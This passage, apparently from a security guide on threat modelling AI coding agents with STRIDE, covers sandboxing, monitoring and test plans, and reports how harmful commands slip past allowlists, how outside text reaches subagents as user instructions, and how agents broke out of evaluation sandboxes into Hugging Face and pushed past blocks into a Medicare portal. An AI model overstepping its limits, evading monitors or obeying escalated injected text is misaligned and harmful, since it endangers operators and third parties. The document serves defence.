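| Process sandbox | The kernel and usually the user account, installed programs and files, except where a rule blocks access | Little beyond their own set of limits | A missing rule, a fault in the rules or a kernel flaw |
| Container | The kernel and any folders or connections passed in | A separate view of files, processes and the network | A kernel flaw or a connection that grants too much |
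| Virtual machine | The hardware, the hypervisor that divides it up, and any folders or services connected to it | A complete operating system with its own kernel | A hypervisor flaw or a connection that grants too much |

A virtual machine gives the best protection against AC-21. Someone who exploits a kernel flaw from a process sandbox or container may gain control of the host. In a virtual machine, they gain control only of the guest kernel, and they still need a flaw in the hypervisor or in something connected to the virtual machine to reach the host.

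The agent's connections to the host matter as much as the isolation technology. If the virtual machine and the host share the workspace folder, an editor on the host can still run a file that the agent wrote, so AC-20 remains possible. A container that can send commands to Docker on the host can have it start another container with more access. A separate kernel prevents neither attack, because the host's own software performs the harmful action.

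Isolation in cloud services can have gaps too. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, tested Amazon's AgentCore, a service for running agents, and found a way around the block on external network access in its code sandbox. The metadata service, which gives each of AgentCore's small virtual machines information about itself, also didn't require session tokens. A company that relies on a cloud provider for isolation still needs to test the network limits and look for credentials that the agent's programs could request.

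The invoicing company gives each session its own virtual machine, with a fresh copy of the repository, no shared folders and no connection to host services except the egress proxy. The company deletes the machine after the task, so if a hostile package alters the compiler, the altered compiler does not carry over to the next session.

A virtual machine uses more memory and takes longer to start than a container, and developers can't open the agent's folder directly in their usual editor. A team that finds this too inconvenient could use containers for its own code and save virtual machines for outsiders' repositories. That would leave the risk that a compromised dependency exploits a kernel flaw while the agent works on the team's own code.

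### Monitoring processes and system calls

Process monitoring records which program started, which program started it and with what arguments. System-call monitoring adds the files it opened and the connections it made. A test suite can produce millions of system calls, so nobody can review them all. The company stores the process records and raises an alert only for a few events that cross a boundary:

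- a session tries to contact a host service other than the proxy;
- a program in the virtual machine tries to change the kernel or attach another disk;
- a host program runs a file that came from a session;
- somebody changes the sandbox program or its settings outside a planned update.

None of these should happen during a date fix, so the security engineer can investigate each one.

A virtual machine makes this monitoring harder because little of what happens inside it is visible from the host. The company has to run a monitor inside the virtual machine, where an attacker who takes over the kernel can switch it off. The monitor therefore sends its records to a log server immediately, and the server raises an alert if the records stop while the session is still running.

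### Harmful commands that the harness approves

An allowlist names the commands that the harness may run without asking. Researchers have found several weaknesses that let a harmful command get past such a list.

HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) describes a parsing error in Cursor, which was fixed in version 2.0. The shell expanded a piece of shorthand into a second command that the harness hadn't recognised, so an approved command could contain an unapproved one. In Pillar's Codex finding, the harness recognised the command but approved it by name, although its arguments and the repository's settings could make it do more than read.

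NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail* describes a flaw that let Cursor run certain commands built into the shell without approval, even if they weren't on the allowlist. An attacker could use them to change environment variables that affect trusted commands. *The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026) shows that a developer might then run the attacker's code by approving an ordinary command for listing Git branches. Reading the approval prompt carefully wouldn't have revealed this, because Cursor had already made the harmful change without a prompt.

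Pillar reported the flaw in August 2025, and Cursor released its fix in January 2026. Cursor now requires approval for any command its parser can't classify, and it describes the allowlist as "best-effort" in its guidance. Lisichkin argues that vendors should abandon allowlists altogether and let agents run any command in an isolated environment. Six months later, he and his colleagues published seven flaws, most of which got around the isolation, so his argument now looks weaker.

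An allowlist is still useful for reducing approval prompts, provided the team doesn't treat it as a security boundary. The invoicing company assumes that any command in the sandbox may be harmful, and relies on the virtual machine, the proxy and the limited token to contain it. It also starts each command with a fresh set of environment variables, so one command's changes to them can't affect the next.

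An automatic reviewer replaces the fixed list with a language model that judges each proposed action. It can consider the action's arguments and context, but an attacker can try to mislead it. In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the rush to deploy AI for cyber defence, demonstrated this on Claude Code and Codex (The Hacker News, 2026).

Researchers took a copy of geopy, an open-source library, and added a harmful program disguised as a security checker. The library's documentation recommended the checker. They then asked each agent to test the library's security, with the automatic reviewer switched on. The agents examined the checker, judged it safe and ran it without asking the user. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.8 noticed that the program didn't match the source code supplied with it, but ran it anyway.

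The attack worked unchanged on several Claude models and on GPT-5.5. The researchers repeated it "numerous times, with success", but give no success rate. They stopped once their program had run and did not try to break out of a sandbox. The attack fell outside both vendors' security disclosure policies. The researchers informed Anthropic and OpenAI anyway, and report no fix in their brief.

Automatic reviewers do stop some attacks. He et al. tried three known prompt injection methods on Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, with the harmful code in plain view, and none succeeded while the reviewer was on. Together, the two results suggest that a reviewer can block obvious attacks but is much less reliable when the attacker has disguised the harm as part of the task.

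The AI Now Institute advises against letting any agent that can run arbitrary code read untrusted data. Strict adherence would prevent the invoicing company's agent from reading bug reports. The company follows the advice for security reviews of outsiders' code, where the agent can read and search files but has no shell. If a review requires running the code, a person starts it in a separate virtual machine with no credentials and no network access. For bug reports, the company accepts the risk and depends on its other limits.

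### Approval prompts that people don't read

Some indirect evidence supports NVIDIA's warning that people approve prompts without reading them. The AI Now Institute cites a review of research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's suggestions, and notes that Anthropic itself uses the term "prompt fatigue". This makes the problem plausible, but it doesn't show how often developers approve a coding agent's requests without reading them.

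A high approval rate doesn't show whether developers read the requests. If 98 of every 100 requests are harmless, a developer who reads everything will approve 98% and one who reads nothing will approve 100%. The company can learn more by occasionally inserting a test request that a careful reader would refuse, such as one to copy the payment key. The harness never carries out the test request, even if the developer approves it. If developers approve 6 out of 20 tests, the approval prompts are failing to stop about 30% of obvious problems, and probably more of the subtle ones. Developers should know about these tests in advance so they don't feel tricked.

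The company follows NVIDIA's advice to keep prompts rare and asks developers to approve only a few exceptional actions, such as adding a new package or changing a build script. Each prompt shows the complete command, the real location of every file it would change, and any text from outsiders that the agent read beforehand. An approval covers that action once, and the developer has to decide again if the agent proposes even a slightly different command.

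Some decisions should go to someone other than the developer using the agent. For example, the platform engineer should approve changes to the agent's permissions, because a developer who has waited an hour for a fix has a reason to approve whatever finishes it.

### Untrusted text that becomes an instruction

Models are trained to rank text by its source, generally with system instructions highest, then the user's messages, then tool results such as a stranger's bug report. AC-23 occurs when the harness later presents a tool result as if the user or the vendor had written it.

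He et al. call this instruction privilege escalation. It occurs when the harness gives text to a model at a higher privilege level than the text's origin level, which is the level at which it first entered the agent. In ordinary prompt injection, the text stays at the lowest level.

Delegation is the simplest route. Many harnesses let the main agent hand part of its work to a subagent, a second model session with its own input:

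1. The main agent reads a file in an outsider's repository, which advises it to delegate a setup step.
2. The main agent writes a task for a subagent that includes the harmful step.
3. The harness starts the subagent and presents the task as a user message.
4. The subagent treats the step as the user's request and carries it out.

In one test, Codex with GPT-5.5 read an instruction to start a server that would give outsiders control of the machine. It recognised the danger and refused, but when the main agent delegated the same instruction, a subagent running the same model started the server. In another test, the automatic reviewer rated the action as high risk but approved it because "the user explicitly approved this exact action". The user had given no approval, but the outsider's text had told the main agent to include a sentence accepting the risk.

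He and colleagues set 13 harmful objectives, including stealing a service key, deleting a database and installing a backdoor on the machine. They tested six harnesses (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Kimi and OpenCode), each running a different model, and allowed up to ten attempts per objective.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Known injection methods, no reviewer | No objectives achieved on Claude Code, Codex or Kimi; at most 7 of 13 with any one method on the others |
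| Delegation, no reviewer | All 13 objectives on all six harnesses |
| Delegation, automatic reviewer on | All 13 on the three harnesses that have a reviewer |
| Persistent goals and scheduled tasks | All 13 on each of the four routes tested |

"All 13" means that each objective succeeded at least once. Without a reviewer, individual attempts succeeded 31.7% of the time on Claude Code and 100% on Codex, with the others in between. Even the lowest rate gives little protection against repeated attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.317)³, or about 68%.

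The researchers also gave the attacker's text system-level status by installing a custom subagent with that text as its standing instructions. When the instructions stated the harm openly, the attacks succeeded in 55 of 117 combinations of objective and configuration, none of them on Claude Code. When the harm was in a separate script, the attacks eventually succeeded in all 117. Codex's reviewer reduced the success rate per attempt from 100% to 72.2% because it inspected the code that the new function calls would run. Other reviewers might also benefit from being able to inspect this code.

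He and colleagues propose no defence, but they trace the problem to a harness that loses track of where text came from. This suggests a remedy in which the harness labels each text with its origin and keeps the label when the text moves into a subagent, a stored goal or a scheduled task. If the main agent combines several sources, the new text gets the trust level of the least trusted one.

Applied strictly, that rule would label almost every delegated task as untrusted, because the main agent has usually read outside content before it delegates. The invoicing company therefore lets subagents do ordinary work inside the sandbox, but only a message the developer typed can authorise an exceptional action. The harness shows those messages separately to the automatic reviewer. The agent also can't create goals, schedules or custom subagents without approval.

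For detection, a script compares each approval with the developer's recorded messages. It alerts the security engineer if the reviewer approved an action as user-requested when only the main agent had requested it. A daily list of new goals, schedules and subagents helps to find instructions that would otherwise take effect days later, when nobody would connect them with the original file.

### An agent that exceeds its task

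AC-24 has no attacker. Suppose a test for the date fix needs a database that the agent can't reach. A person would probably ask for help. The agent might instead find a service with more access than its own and use it to try to get the test to pass, even though none of these steps is part of what the developer wanted.

The most serious known case occurred in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in internal cybersecurity evaluations got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The main model was an internal research model running with reduced safeguards, so the incident doesn't show how often an ordinary coding agent would do this.

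The agents were supposed to exploit test software and retrieve an answer, but many looked for the answers elsewhere, which led them to Hugging Face. Some recognised the limit on their authority, including one that noted in its reasoning that the action was "arguably unauthorized" and then went on to consider the goal. Another paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, until a different agent told it to go ahead. An agent's ability to describe its limits is therefore poor evidence that it will keep to them.

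Much of the activity came from tasks that the agents couldn't finish. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. A coding agent needs an acceptable way to fail. In its instruction file, the invoicing company tells the agent to stop and report what is missing if it can't complete a task within its permissions, and the harness ends the session after several refusals at the same boundary. The instruction may make the agent less likely to look for another route, and the limit on refusals works even if the agent ignores the instruction.

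The agents had created the message board by writing to an internal package service that their sandboxes could reach. That service also had internet access, and the agents found a way to make it send requests for them. A sandboxed agent can therefore do whatever it can make connected services do. The invoicing company's agents can read from the package registry but not write to it, and one session can leave data for another only in branches that people review.

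OpenAI had several opportunities to notice what the agents were doing. One of its teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the package service, but the people in charge of the response didn't know the message board's significance. The agents regained internet access by 8 July. A security alert on 19 July led to the investigation that connected the activity to Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them.

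OpenAI responded with more isolated sandboxes, tighter restrictions on access to the internet and model weights, and stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's development. It also used more computing power to monitor the models' written reasoning, so that it can intervene sooner. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also lists regular automated security testing, improved alerts and a centralised process for responding to incidents.

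On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

The invoicing company can apply the lesson about warnings with much less effort. An alert for AC-24 goes to one named security engineer, who can stop any session and revoke its token without asking the developer who started it. Each day, the engineer reviews the refusals from all sessions together. A single refused connection to the registry's upload page might be a harmless mistake, but if eight sessions try it in one afternoon, they may share a faulty instruction, a hostile package or a way of communicating that nobody gave them. The engineer stops all eight and copies each virtual machine before deleting it, to preserve the evidence.

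## Checking that the controls cover the abuse cases

The invoicing company now has 24 abuse-case records, each with a preventive and a detective control. The records don't show whether the controls work or whether an important case is missing. One open-source project has published its threat model and tried part of it on its own past defects, which gives some idea of what to check.

### Apache Magpie's threat model

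The threat model of Apache Magpie (2026) covers an open-source collection of skills for software maintainers. They run the skills on their own machines, in a harness such as Claude Code or Codex, to sort bug reports, review changes and deal with security flaws. The maintainers of Apache Airflow, a program for scheduling data processing, use the collection to investigate security reports, according to Apache Magpie's website.

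The STRIDE part of the model deals with 15 security skills. When somebody reports a flaw by email, the maintainers discuss it in a private tracker but prepare the fix in a public repository. Until they publish an advisory, outsiders mustn't notice that the fix concerns security. The model has five trust boundaries for this work:

- B1 lies between untrusted text and the skill that reads it.
- B2 lies between the skill and the private tracker.
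- B3 lies between the private tracker and the public repository.
- B4 lies between the time before the advisory and the time after it.
- B5 lies between the agent's machine and outside services.

B4 is unusual because a data flow diagram can't show it. A sentence about a flaw may change from secret to public within a day while staying in the same place.

The five adversaries are a malicious reporter, a public contributor looking for clues, a compromised dependency, an attacker on the network and a negligent insider. None of them is an agent that makes mistakes on its own. When the maintainers widened the model to the whole project in October 2026, they added an agent steered by outside text, but that still doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes.

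Each row of the STRIDE table has an identifier, a letter, an adversary, a boundary, a threat and its mitigations. The mitigations refer to a numbered list of 36 controls, and another list describes 11 residual risks. To judge a row, a reader has to check it against both lists.

Row A.4, marked E, covers a reporter whose email tells the agent to act as a different skill and apply a patch to the public repository. It lists two mitigations. M.6 makes report sorting read-only on the public repository, and M.7 is "skill-scope discipline", meaning that one skill doesn't start another. Somebody who read only the row would count two barriers, but the numbered list describes M.7 as a convention for writing skills, which no program enforces. Residual risk 9 is that nothing would block an agent at runtime if an injection got it to behave as another skill. The maintainers accept this risk and will reconsider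 it after any reported case.

Row D.3, marked T, covers a compromised dependency that adds a commit to the branch containing a fix. The row's controls are mandatory commit signing and a reviewer's check of the signed commits. In the numbered list, however, signing is only "expected", because each project that uses Magpie sets its own policy. Residual risk 10 is that a dependency that gets around signing on the agent's machine evades the control entirely.

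Such cross-reading also reveals other discrepancies. Row A.6 uses M.9 for archived email headers, but the numbered list uses it for a comment the agent writes whenever it changes a report's status. A team can find such errors in its own model in an afternoon.

### Twelve disclosure rows and one for spoofing

A count of the rows gives these totals:

| Skill family | S | T | R | I | D | E | Total |
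|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Importing reports | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| B. Sorting reports | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| C. Assigning CVE numbers | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| D. Publishing fixes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| E. Closing reports | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| F. Writing the security model | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 1 | 9 | 5 | 12 | 1 | 5 | 33 |

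Much of the imbalance makes sense because these skills handle secrets that they must eventually help to publish, so disclosure is the obvious danger. The maintainers also exclude denial of service against GitHub, mailing-list archives and the CVE service. Some rows could fall under a different STRIDE category. Feeding the agent a false answer from the CVE service counts here as tampering, but another analyst might call it spoofing.

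The 12 zeros are harder to judge because most have no stated reason in the threat model. STRIDE-per-element would have required the modellers to consider those threats. Of the invoicing company's 92 questions, 22 each are about tampering, disclosure and denial of service. Magpie's only denial-of-service row is about a flood of emails, although the project has fixed a defect that let a crafted marker crash a statistics tool. That tool is not one of the security skills, but they also read text from strangers, and the table has no row for text that crashes one of them.

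An even spread of abuse cases across the STRIDE categories wouldn't prove much either. The company's own records have 3 cases of spoofing, 4 of tampering, 3 of repudiation, 5 of information disclosure, 4 of denial of service and 5 of elevation of privilege, partly because the team went through one category at a time and looked for a few cases in each. A short reason for each category with no cases is better evidence that somebody considered it.

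### Sorting the mitigations

Magpie's table has a single column for mitigations, so a row can look complete with prevention alone. Here is one row for each letter, with its controls sorted into the two kinds:

| Row | Threat | Preventive | Detective | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.5 (S) | A reporter forges a committer's email address | The agent gives no authority to identity claims in email | None | Nobody learns of repeated attempts |
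| E.2 (T) | A published CVE record differs from the one submitted | Encrypted connections; a person checks each stage | A later sweep compares the records | The sweep covers only reports closed in the last 90 days |
| B.6 (R) | An insider closes a report and disputes who did it | None | The agent comments on its own changes under a separate account | The agent has to write the comment |
| D.1 (I) | The title of a public fix reveals a secret flaw | The skill removes words such as "vulnerability" | None | Nothing checks the title after publication |
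| A.7 (D) | A reporter floods the mailing list | Moderators of the list | None | The maintainers accept this risk |
| C.3 (E) | A dependency steals the token for the CVE service | Limited destinations and permissions; short-lived tokens | None | Nothing compares the token's use with the agent's sessions |

By a rough count, only six of the 36 mitigations detect anything, and four of those just write a record that somebody has to look up. The other two draw attention by themselves: the sweep of CVE records, and a warning that the import skill places above an email when it detects an injection.

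The gap in D.1 matters because four of the project's past defects involved wording on public pages that could reveal a secret flaw. A script that searches new public titles for the same words every few minutes would need few resources. It couldn't undo the disclosure, but it would alert the maintainers that they need to publish the advisory sooner.

Four of the five repudiation rows rely on M.9, which depends on the agent following the instructions in its skill. The maintainers warn that a sentence in a skill isn't a runtime control. The tracker's record of changes would be a better source because the agent doesn't write it.

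### A backtest on past defects

The newer part of the model helps maintainers decide what to do with reports of flaws in Magpie itself. It lists 36 properties that Magpie claims and 17 that it disclaims. Maintainers first look for a reason to close a report, such as an unsupported component, an excluded attacker or a disclaimer. If they find none, they check whether the flaw violates a claimed property. A disclaimer that is too broad can therefore lead them to close a report of a real defect.

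To look for such mistakes, the maintainers took about 40 past issues, code changes and scanner alerts and routed them "blind" through the draft. Three parts of the draft would have dismissed defects that the project had already fixed:

- The draft listed development tools as unsupported. One of them had followed symbolic links out of the sandbox.
- A disclaimer about blocked shell commands also covered the harness's limits on editing files, some of which had been ineffective.
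- A disclaimer about limits on individual callers also covered the policy file that sets those limits, which an agent had been able to edit.

The maintainers narrowed all three, and two more in a later review. They also added five properties to fill gaps the backtest exposed, including one about crafted markers that crash a tool. None of the fixed defects would now lead to a closed report.

That last result is weaker than it sounds because the maintainers had already adjusted the model to fit those defects. The sample also excludes undiscovered defects, and Magpie has no published security advisories to draw on. The five mistakes are better evidence that backtesting is worthwhile. The maintainers now repeat the backtest before changing the model, and if a change would dismiss a fixed defect, their only option is to narrow the claim.

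The invoicing company can do the same with its last 30 agent-related bugs and incidents. It sets ten aside. For each of the other 20, it checks which record covers it and whether any written reason for discarding a question would have ruled it out. After correcting the model, it repeats these checks on the ten it set aside.

### Ratings of residual risk

Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, takes a different approach. The paper describes Rel(AI)Build, a set of ordinary programs that check an agent's definition, permissions and progress without asking a model to judge them. Its threat table maps seven threats to controls and rates what remains:

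| Threat | Main controls | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Human review; flags on files outside the task | Medium |
| Privilege escalation | A fixed list of tools for each type of agent; limits on where it can write | Low |
| Altered agent definitions | Hashes, a stamped lock file and an audit log | Low to medium |
| Leaked credentials | A scanner with 13 patterns; secrets in the system's keychain | Low |
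| Endless repair loops | A limit of three attempts | Low |
| Trusted tools misused by an attacker | A blocklist of commands and file paths | Low to medium |
| Hostile settings in an opened repository | The blocklist, checks before each command and human confirmation | Low to medium |

One-word ratings show readers where to look first, but Madatha doesn't define the scale, and two of the "low" ratings seem optimistic. One relies on lists of tools, which only restrict an agent if the harness enforces them, and Madatha reports that Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro do little or nothing to enforce them at that level. The other relies on a scanner with 13 patterns, which will miss keys in other formats. Magpie's residual risks are written as sentences, and most include an event that would require reassessing the risk, so a reader can tell when an assessment no longer holds. The invoicing company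 also uses sentences and adds a rating only to sort the list.

Madatha tested the controls with 10 altered files, 15 agent definitions that declared forbidden tools and 20 strings that the blocklist should catch. The controls caught all 45. Madatha stresses that the researchers built these inputs to be caught, so the result shows only that the checks work as written. Even if the 20 strings had been a random sample of real attacks, a blocklist that misses 14% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of catching all 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

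The tests also didn't check whether the audit log reveals a deleted line. The paper calls the log "hash-chained", but in the procedure it prints, each line's hash covers only that line, so an intruder could delete a line without causing a mismatch. A test that deletes a line would show whether the real program has this weakness.

Another of Madatha's controls compares the files an agent changed with the files it registered for each requirement, and reports any it failed to register. But a steered agent could register a harmful change under a legitimate requirement, and the check would not report it. Madatha describes this part as an honour system and relies on human review to back it up.

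### When both controls fail together

Suppose prevention stops 95% of attempts at some abuse case, and detection catches 80% of the rest in time. The numbers are invented, but the calculation is general:

(1 − 0.95) × (1 − 0.80) = 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01

If prevention misses 5% of attempts and detection independently misses 20%, 1% of attempts succeed. If the fault that lets an attempt past prevention always disables detection too, 5% succeed. If it does so half the time, 0.05 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 3%, succeed.

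The 80% has to be the detection rate for attempts that got past prevention, and it is easy to measure the rate for blocked attempts instead. The invoicing company's proxy, for example, detects every connection it refuses and none that bypass it.

Magpie has a similar dependency. If planted text gets the agent to abandon its skill, M.7 has failed, and the agent may no longer write the comment that M.9 requires. To find controls that can fail together, the company lists what each control depends on, including the machine, the credential and the person who reads the alert. Anything that appears under both controls in a record needs a closer look.

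Over 100 independent attempts, a 1% success rate still gives an attacker about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### When most alerts are false

Suppose the company's agents perform 10,000 actions a day and one of them is harmful. A monitor detects 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

| | Actions per day | Alerts per day |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1 | 0.9 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | About 100 |

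Fewer than 1% of the alerts are real (0.9 ÷ 100.9 ≈ 0.009). Reading them all at five minutes each would take the security engineer more than eight hours a day. The engineer would probably start skimming before the end of the first week, and the 90% detection rate would then be of little use.

A better model might reduce false alarms, but monitoring fewer actions is often easier. If only 200 of the 10,000 actions cross a trust boundary and the harmful one is among them, the same monitor produces about two false alerts a day, and roughly 31% of its alerts are real. It then misses any harm that stays within the boundary, such as a bad line in the date function, so code review has to cover that. Decoy credentials produce even fewer false alarms.

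### When detection comes too late

Detection can avert harm only if

detection time + response time < time to harm

The PocketOS database was deleted in nine seconds, so no alert to a person could have helped. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions works by increasing the time to harm.

The company can use the same reasoning to decide how long to wait before releasing code. It compares signatures with session records every midnight, so a bad commit merged just after midnight may go unnoticed for 24 hours, and the engineer might need another two hours to remove it. If the company releases code four hours after merging it, customers will receive that commit before it is removed, whereas a 30-hour wait leaves enough time to remove it. The calculation uses the longest likely delay because an attacker can choose when to act.

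A breach in Australia shows how long detection and response can take. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* says the prime minister dated the breach to 18 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, puts it in the early hours of 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in UTC.

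| Event | Date | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 18 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | By 12 August | About eight weeks |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 10 September | About four weeks |
| The agency's security team sees the email | 11 September | About 36 hours |
| The agency confirms the flaw | 15 September | Four days |

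OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past runs. It said it spent the next four weeks "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. OpenAI then emailed a public mailbox that the agency checked once a day, which added to the delay.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The agent did read non-public files and write a small test file to the server, all in about an hour, so faster notice wouldn't have prevented it. But the agency didn't know for 12 weeks about a flaw that somebody else could have used.

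The portal could have detected the agent much earlier. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports the prime minister as saying that blocks kept refusing the agent until it found a way around them. An alert on those refusals might have reached someone the same day. He said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that the resulting review made 18 recommendations, including mandatory reporting of AI incidents within set deadlines.

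The invoicing company can start by testing its public security mailbox. Once a quarter, an outside colleague reports an invented flaw to that address, and the security engineer measures how long someone takes to act on the report.

### A test for every control

The record for AC-01 already describes its test. The others need one for each control:

| Case | Test of the preventive control | Test of the detective control |
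|---|---|---|
| AC-02 | Approve a change from an account without write access | Have a session read that comment, then edit an unrelated file |
| AC-03 | Request an unlisted package | Check that the refusal raises an alert |
| AC-04 | Use an expired token | Use a valid token when no session is open |
| AC-05 | Push an unsigned commit | Sign a test commit with the agent's key but without a session |
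| AC-06 | Try to change the log from the sandbox | Delete a record from a copy of the log |
| AC-07 | Skip a test and look for it in the pull request | Claim in the summary that all tests passed |
| AC-08 | Create a second instruction file | Check that the file monitor reports it |
| AC-09 | Change one byte of a plugin, then load it | Run the nightly comparison on the same plugin |
| AC-10 | Change a tool description on a test server | Send part of the settings file to a search tool |
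| AC-11 | Push directly to the main branch | Add an unrelated line to the build script |
| AC-12 | Look for secrets from inside the sandbox | Use a decoy key |
| AC-13 | Push to an unlisted repository | Send two megabytes to the permitted one |
| AC-14 | Publish to the public library as the agent | Put a revoked key in a public test repository |
| AC-15 | Print a fake password during a test | Put a decoy directly into the log |
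| AC-16 | Set a ten-cent cap and restart the task | Repeat one command without changing any files |
| AC-17 | Try to delete a test repository as the agent | Check for an alert, then restore a backup |
| AC-18 | Submit one task more than the queue allows | Leave an item waiting past the age limit |
| AC-19 | Crash a check with one pull request and merge another | Set the check to allow everything |
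| AC-20 | Look for folders shared with the host | Run a harmless session file on the host |
| AC-21 | Try to write outside the sandbox | Look for each attempt in the host's records |
| AC-22 | Contact an unlisted address through a permitted command | Try to attach another disk |
| AC-23 | Present a file's text as the developer's approval | Put the false approval in a test record |
| AC-24 | Assign a task that the agent's permissions make impossible | Time how long the engineer takes to stop the session |

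Testers use invented data and a separate test environment. Before testing a detective control, they switch off any preventive control that would stop the attempt, because the company needs detection when prevention fails. They also measure how long it takes a person to act on each alert, and run a normal day's work through each monitor to count false alarms.

Each record has one owner. The lead developer owns AC-05, AC-07, AC-11, AC-14 and AC-18, which are about commits, review and publication. The security engineer owns AC-04, AC-06, AC-12, AC-15 and AC-24, and the platform engineer owns the other 14. Someone other than the owner runs the test, since the person who built a control is likely to try only the failures they had in mind.

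### When to revise the model

Magpie's maintainers require a new STRIDE row for every new skill that drafts changes. They also require a revision of the threat model whenever somebody changes the sandbox settings or reports a flaw that fits none of the model's categories. These rules are sensible, but they depend on people applying them. A skill without a row "does not pass review", yet the project has temporarily stopped requiring an approving review on its main branch. The maintainers also promise a quarterly exercise in which testers play the adversaries, but they acknowledge in their list of residual risks that nobody has scheduled one.

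Agent configuration may be especially easy to forget. In a survey of public repositories, Madatha found that 58% of 6,145 agent configuration files had only one commit. Half of the files were at most about four months old, so some may not have needed a change yet.

The invoicing company reopens the affected records when any of these events occurs:

- The agent gets a new tool, data source or permission.
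- The team changes the harness, model, sandbox or proxy, or a vendor publishes a flaw in one of them.
- A test fails, or its date passes without anyone running it.
- An incident, near miss or outside report fits no existing record.
- A recorded reason for discarding a question stops being true.
- An owner leaves or changes jobs.

The platform engineer also reviews the whole model every six months, starting with the diagram. If the harness has gained a connection that the diagram doesn't show, the team adds the missing flow and asks the three STRIDE questions for that flow before approving the next change to the agent's permissions.

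## How well STRIDE fits coding agents

STRIDE is more than two decades older than coding agents, and several people who assess AI agents for a living argue that it no longer fits. They make three objections:

- The six categories don't cover an agent whose goal has changed. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, makes this argument on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and proposes a method called MAESTRO to fill the gap.
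- An attack can consist entirely of permitted steps that look harmless one at a time. Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, bases this objection on his own reviews of companies' agents.
- Trust boundaries shift as an agent loads tools and memory. Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride*, from a security testing company, comes closest to this objection. It describes an agent as a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor all at once, which one part of a system may trust and another should treat as hostile.

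Huang, Schneider and Bishop Fox all want to keep STRIDE. Huang calls it a good starting point, Schneider says his method augments it, and Bishop Fox recommends combining it with MAESTRO. Schneider and Bishop Fox sell security assessments, so they benefit if customers think STRIDE alone isn't enough, but anyone can check their arguments against an example.

### An agent with the wrong goal

Huang's example is a corrupted stock-trading agent that maximises losses instead of gains, which it might do without exceeding its permissions. Similarly, a planted issue could lead the invoicing company's agent to write a date function that gives one customer an extra month to pay. The agent would need only its normal permission to edit code.

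Kohnfelder and Garg's 1999 memo covers such cases under tampering, where it lists "Causing a trusted entity to modify data improperly". Here the agent is the trusted entity and the date function is the data. Two of the memo's other examples also fit agents well. Under elevation of privilege, it describes a server that performs privileged operations for an unauthorised user. Under information disclosure, it describes a client that reads data from several places and lets information from one reach another, as an agent can when it reads private code and a public issue in the same session.

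But the memo doesn't explain how to recognise an improper change. File permissions can't identify one, because the agent is allowed to edit the date function. Somebody has to compare the change with the task, and none of the six categories prompts a team to write down what the task was. The invoicing company added that comparison itself, in AC-11.

Kohnfelder and Garg also discuss some threats outside the six categories, including privilege misuse, in which an administrator does something risky with full rights, and trust abuse, in which a trusted supplier's product violates the user's privacy, intentionally or not. They write that software can't completely address these threats, so customers also need policies and procedures, and they ask product teams to explain which ones they leave unaddressed. A coding agent combines the two, because it is a trusted supplier's product that can misuse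 its user's privileges as a careless administrator might. A team that considers only the six categories will miss part of this problem and go against the memo's advice.

### Where prompt injection belongs

Researchers disagree about which category prompt injection belongs to. Zhang and colleagues treat it as tampering, because untrusted text changes the prompt. In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) treat it as elevation of privilege, because they regard getting past a model's safety training as gaining a privilege. In *ASTRIDE*, Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025) add a seventh category, A, for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, poisoned context, unsafe tool calls and subverted reasoning.

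These answers partly describe different steps in the same attack. The text enters the prompt, then the model gives it too much authority, and then the agent leaks or damages something. The invoicing company chooses the STRIDE letter by the step where its control acts, so it can use any of these answers.

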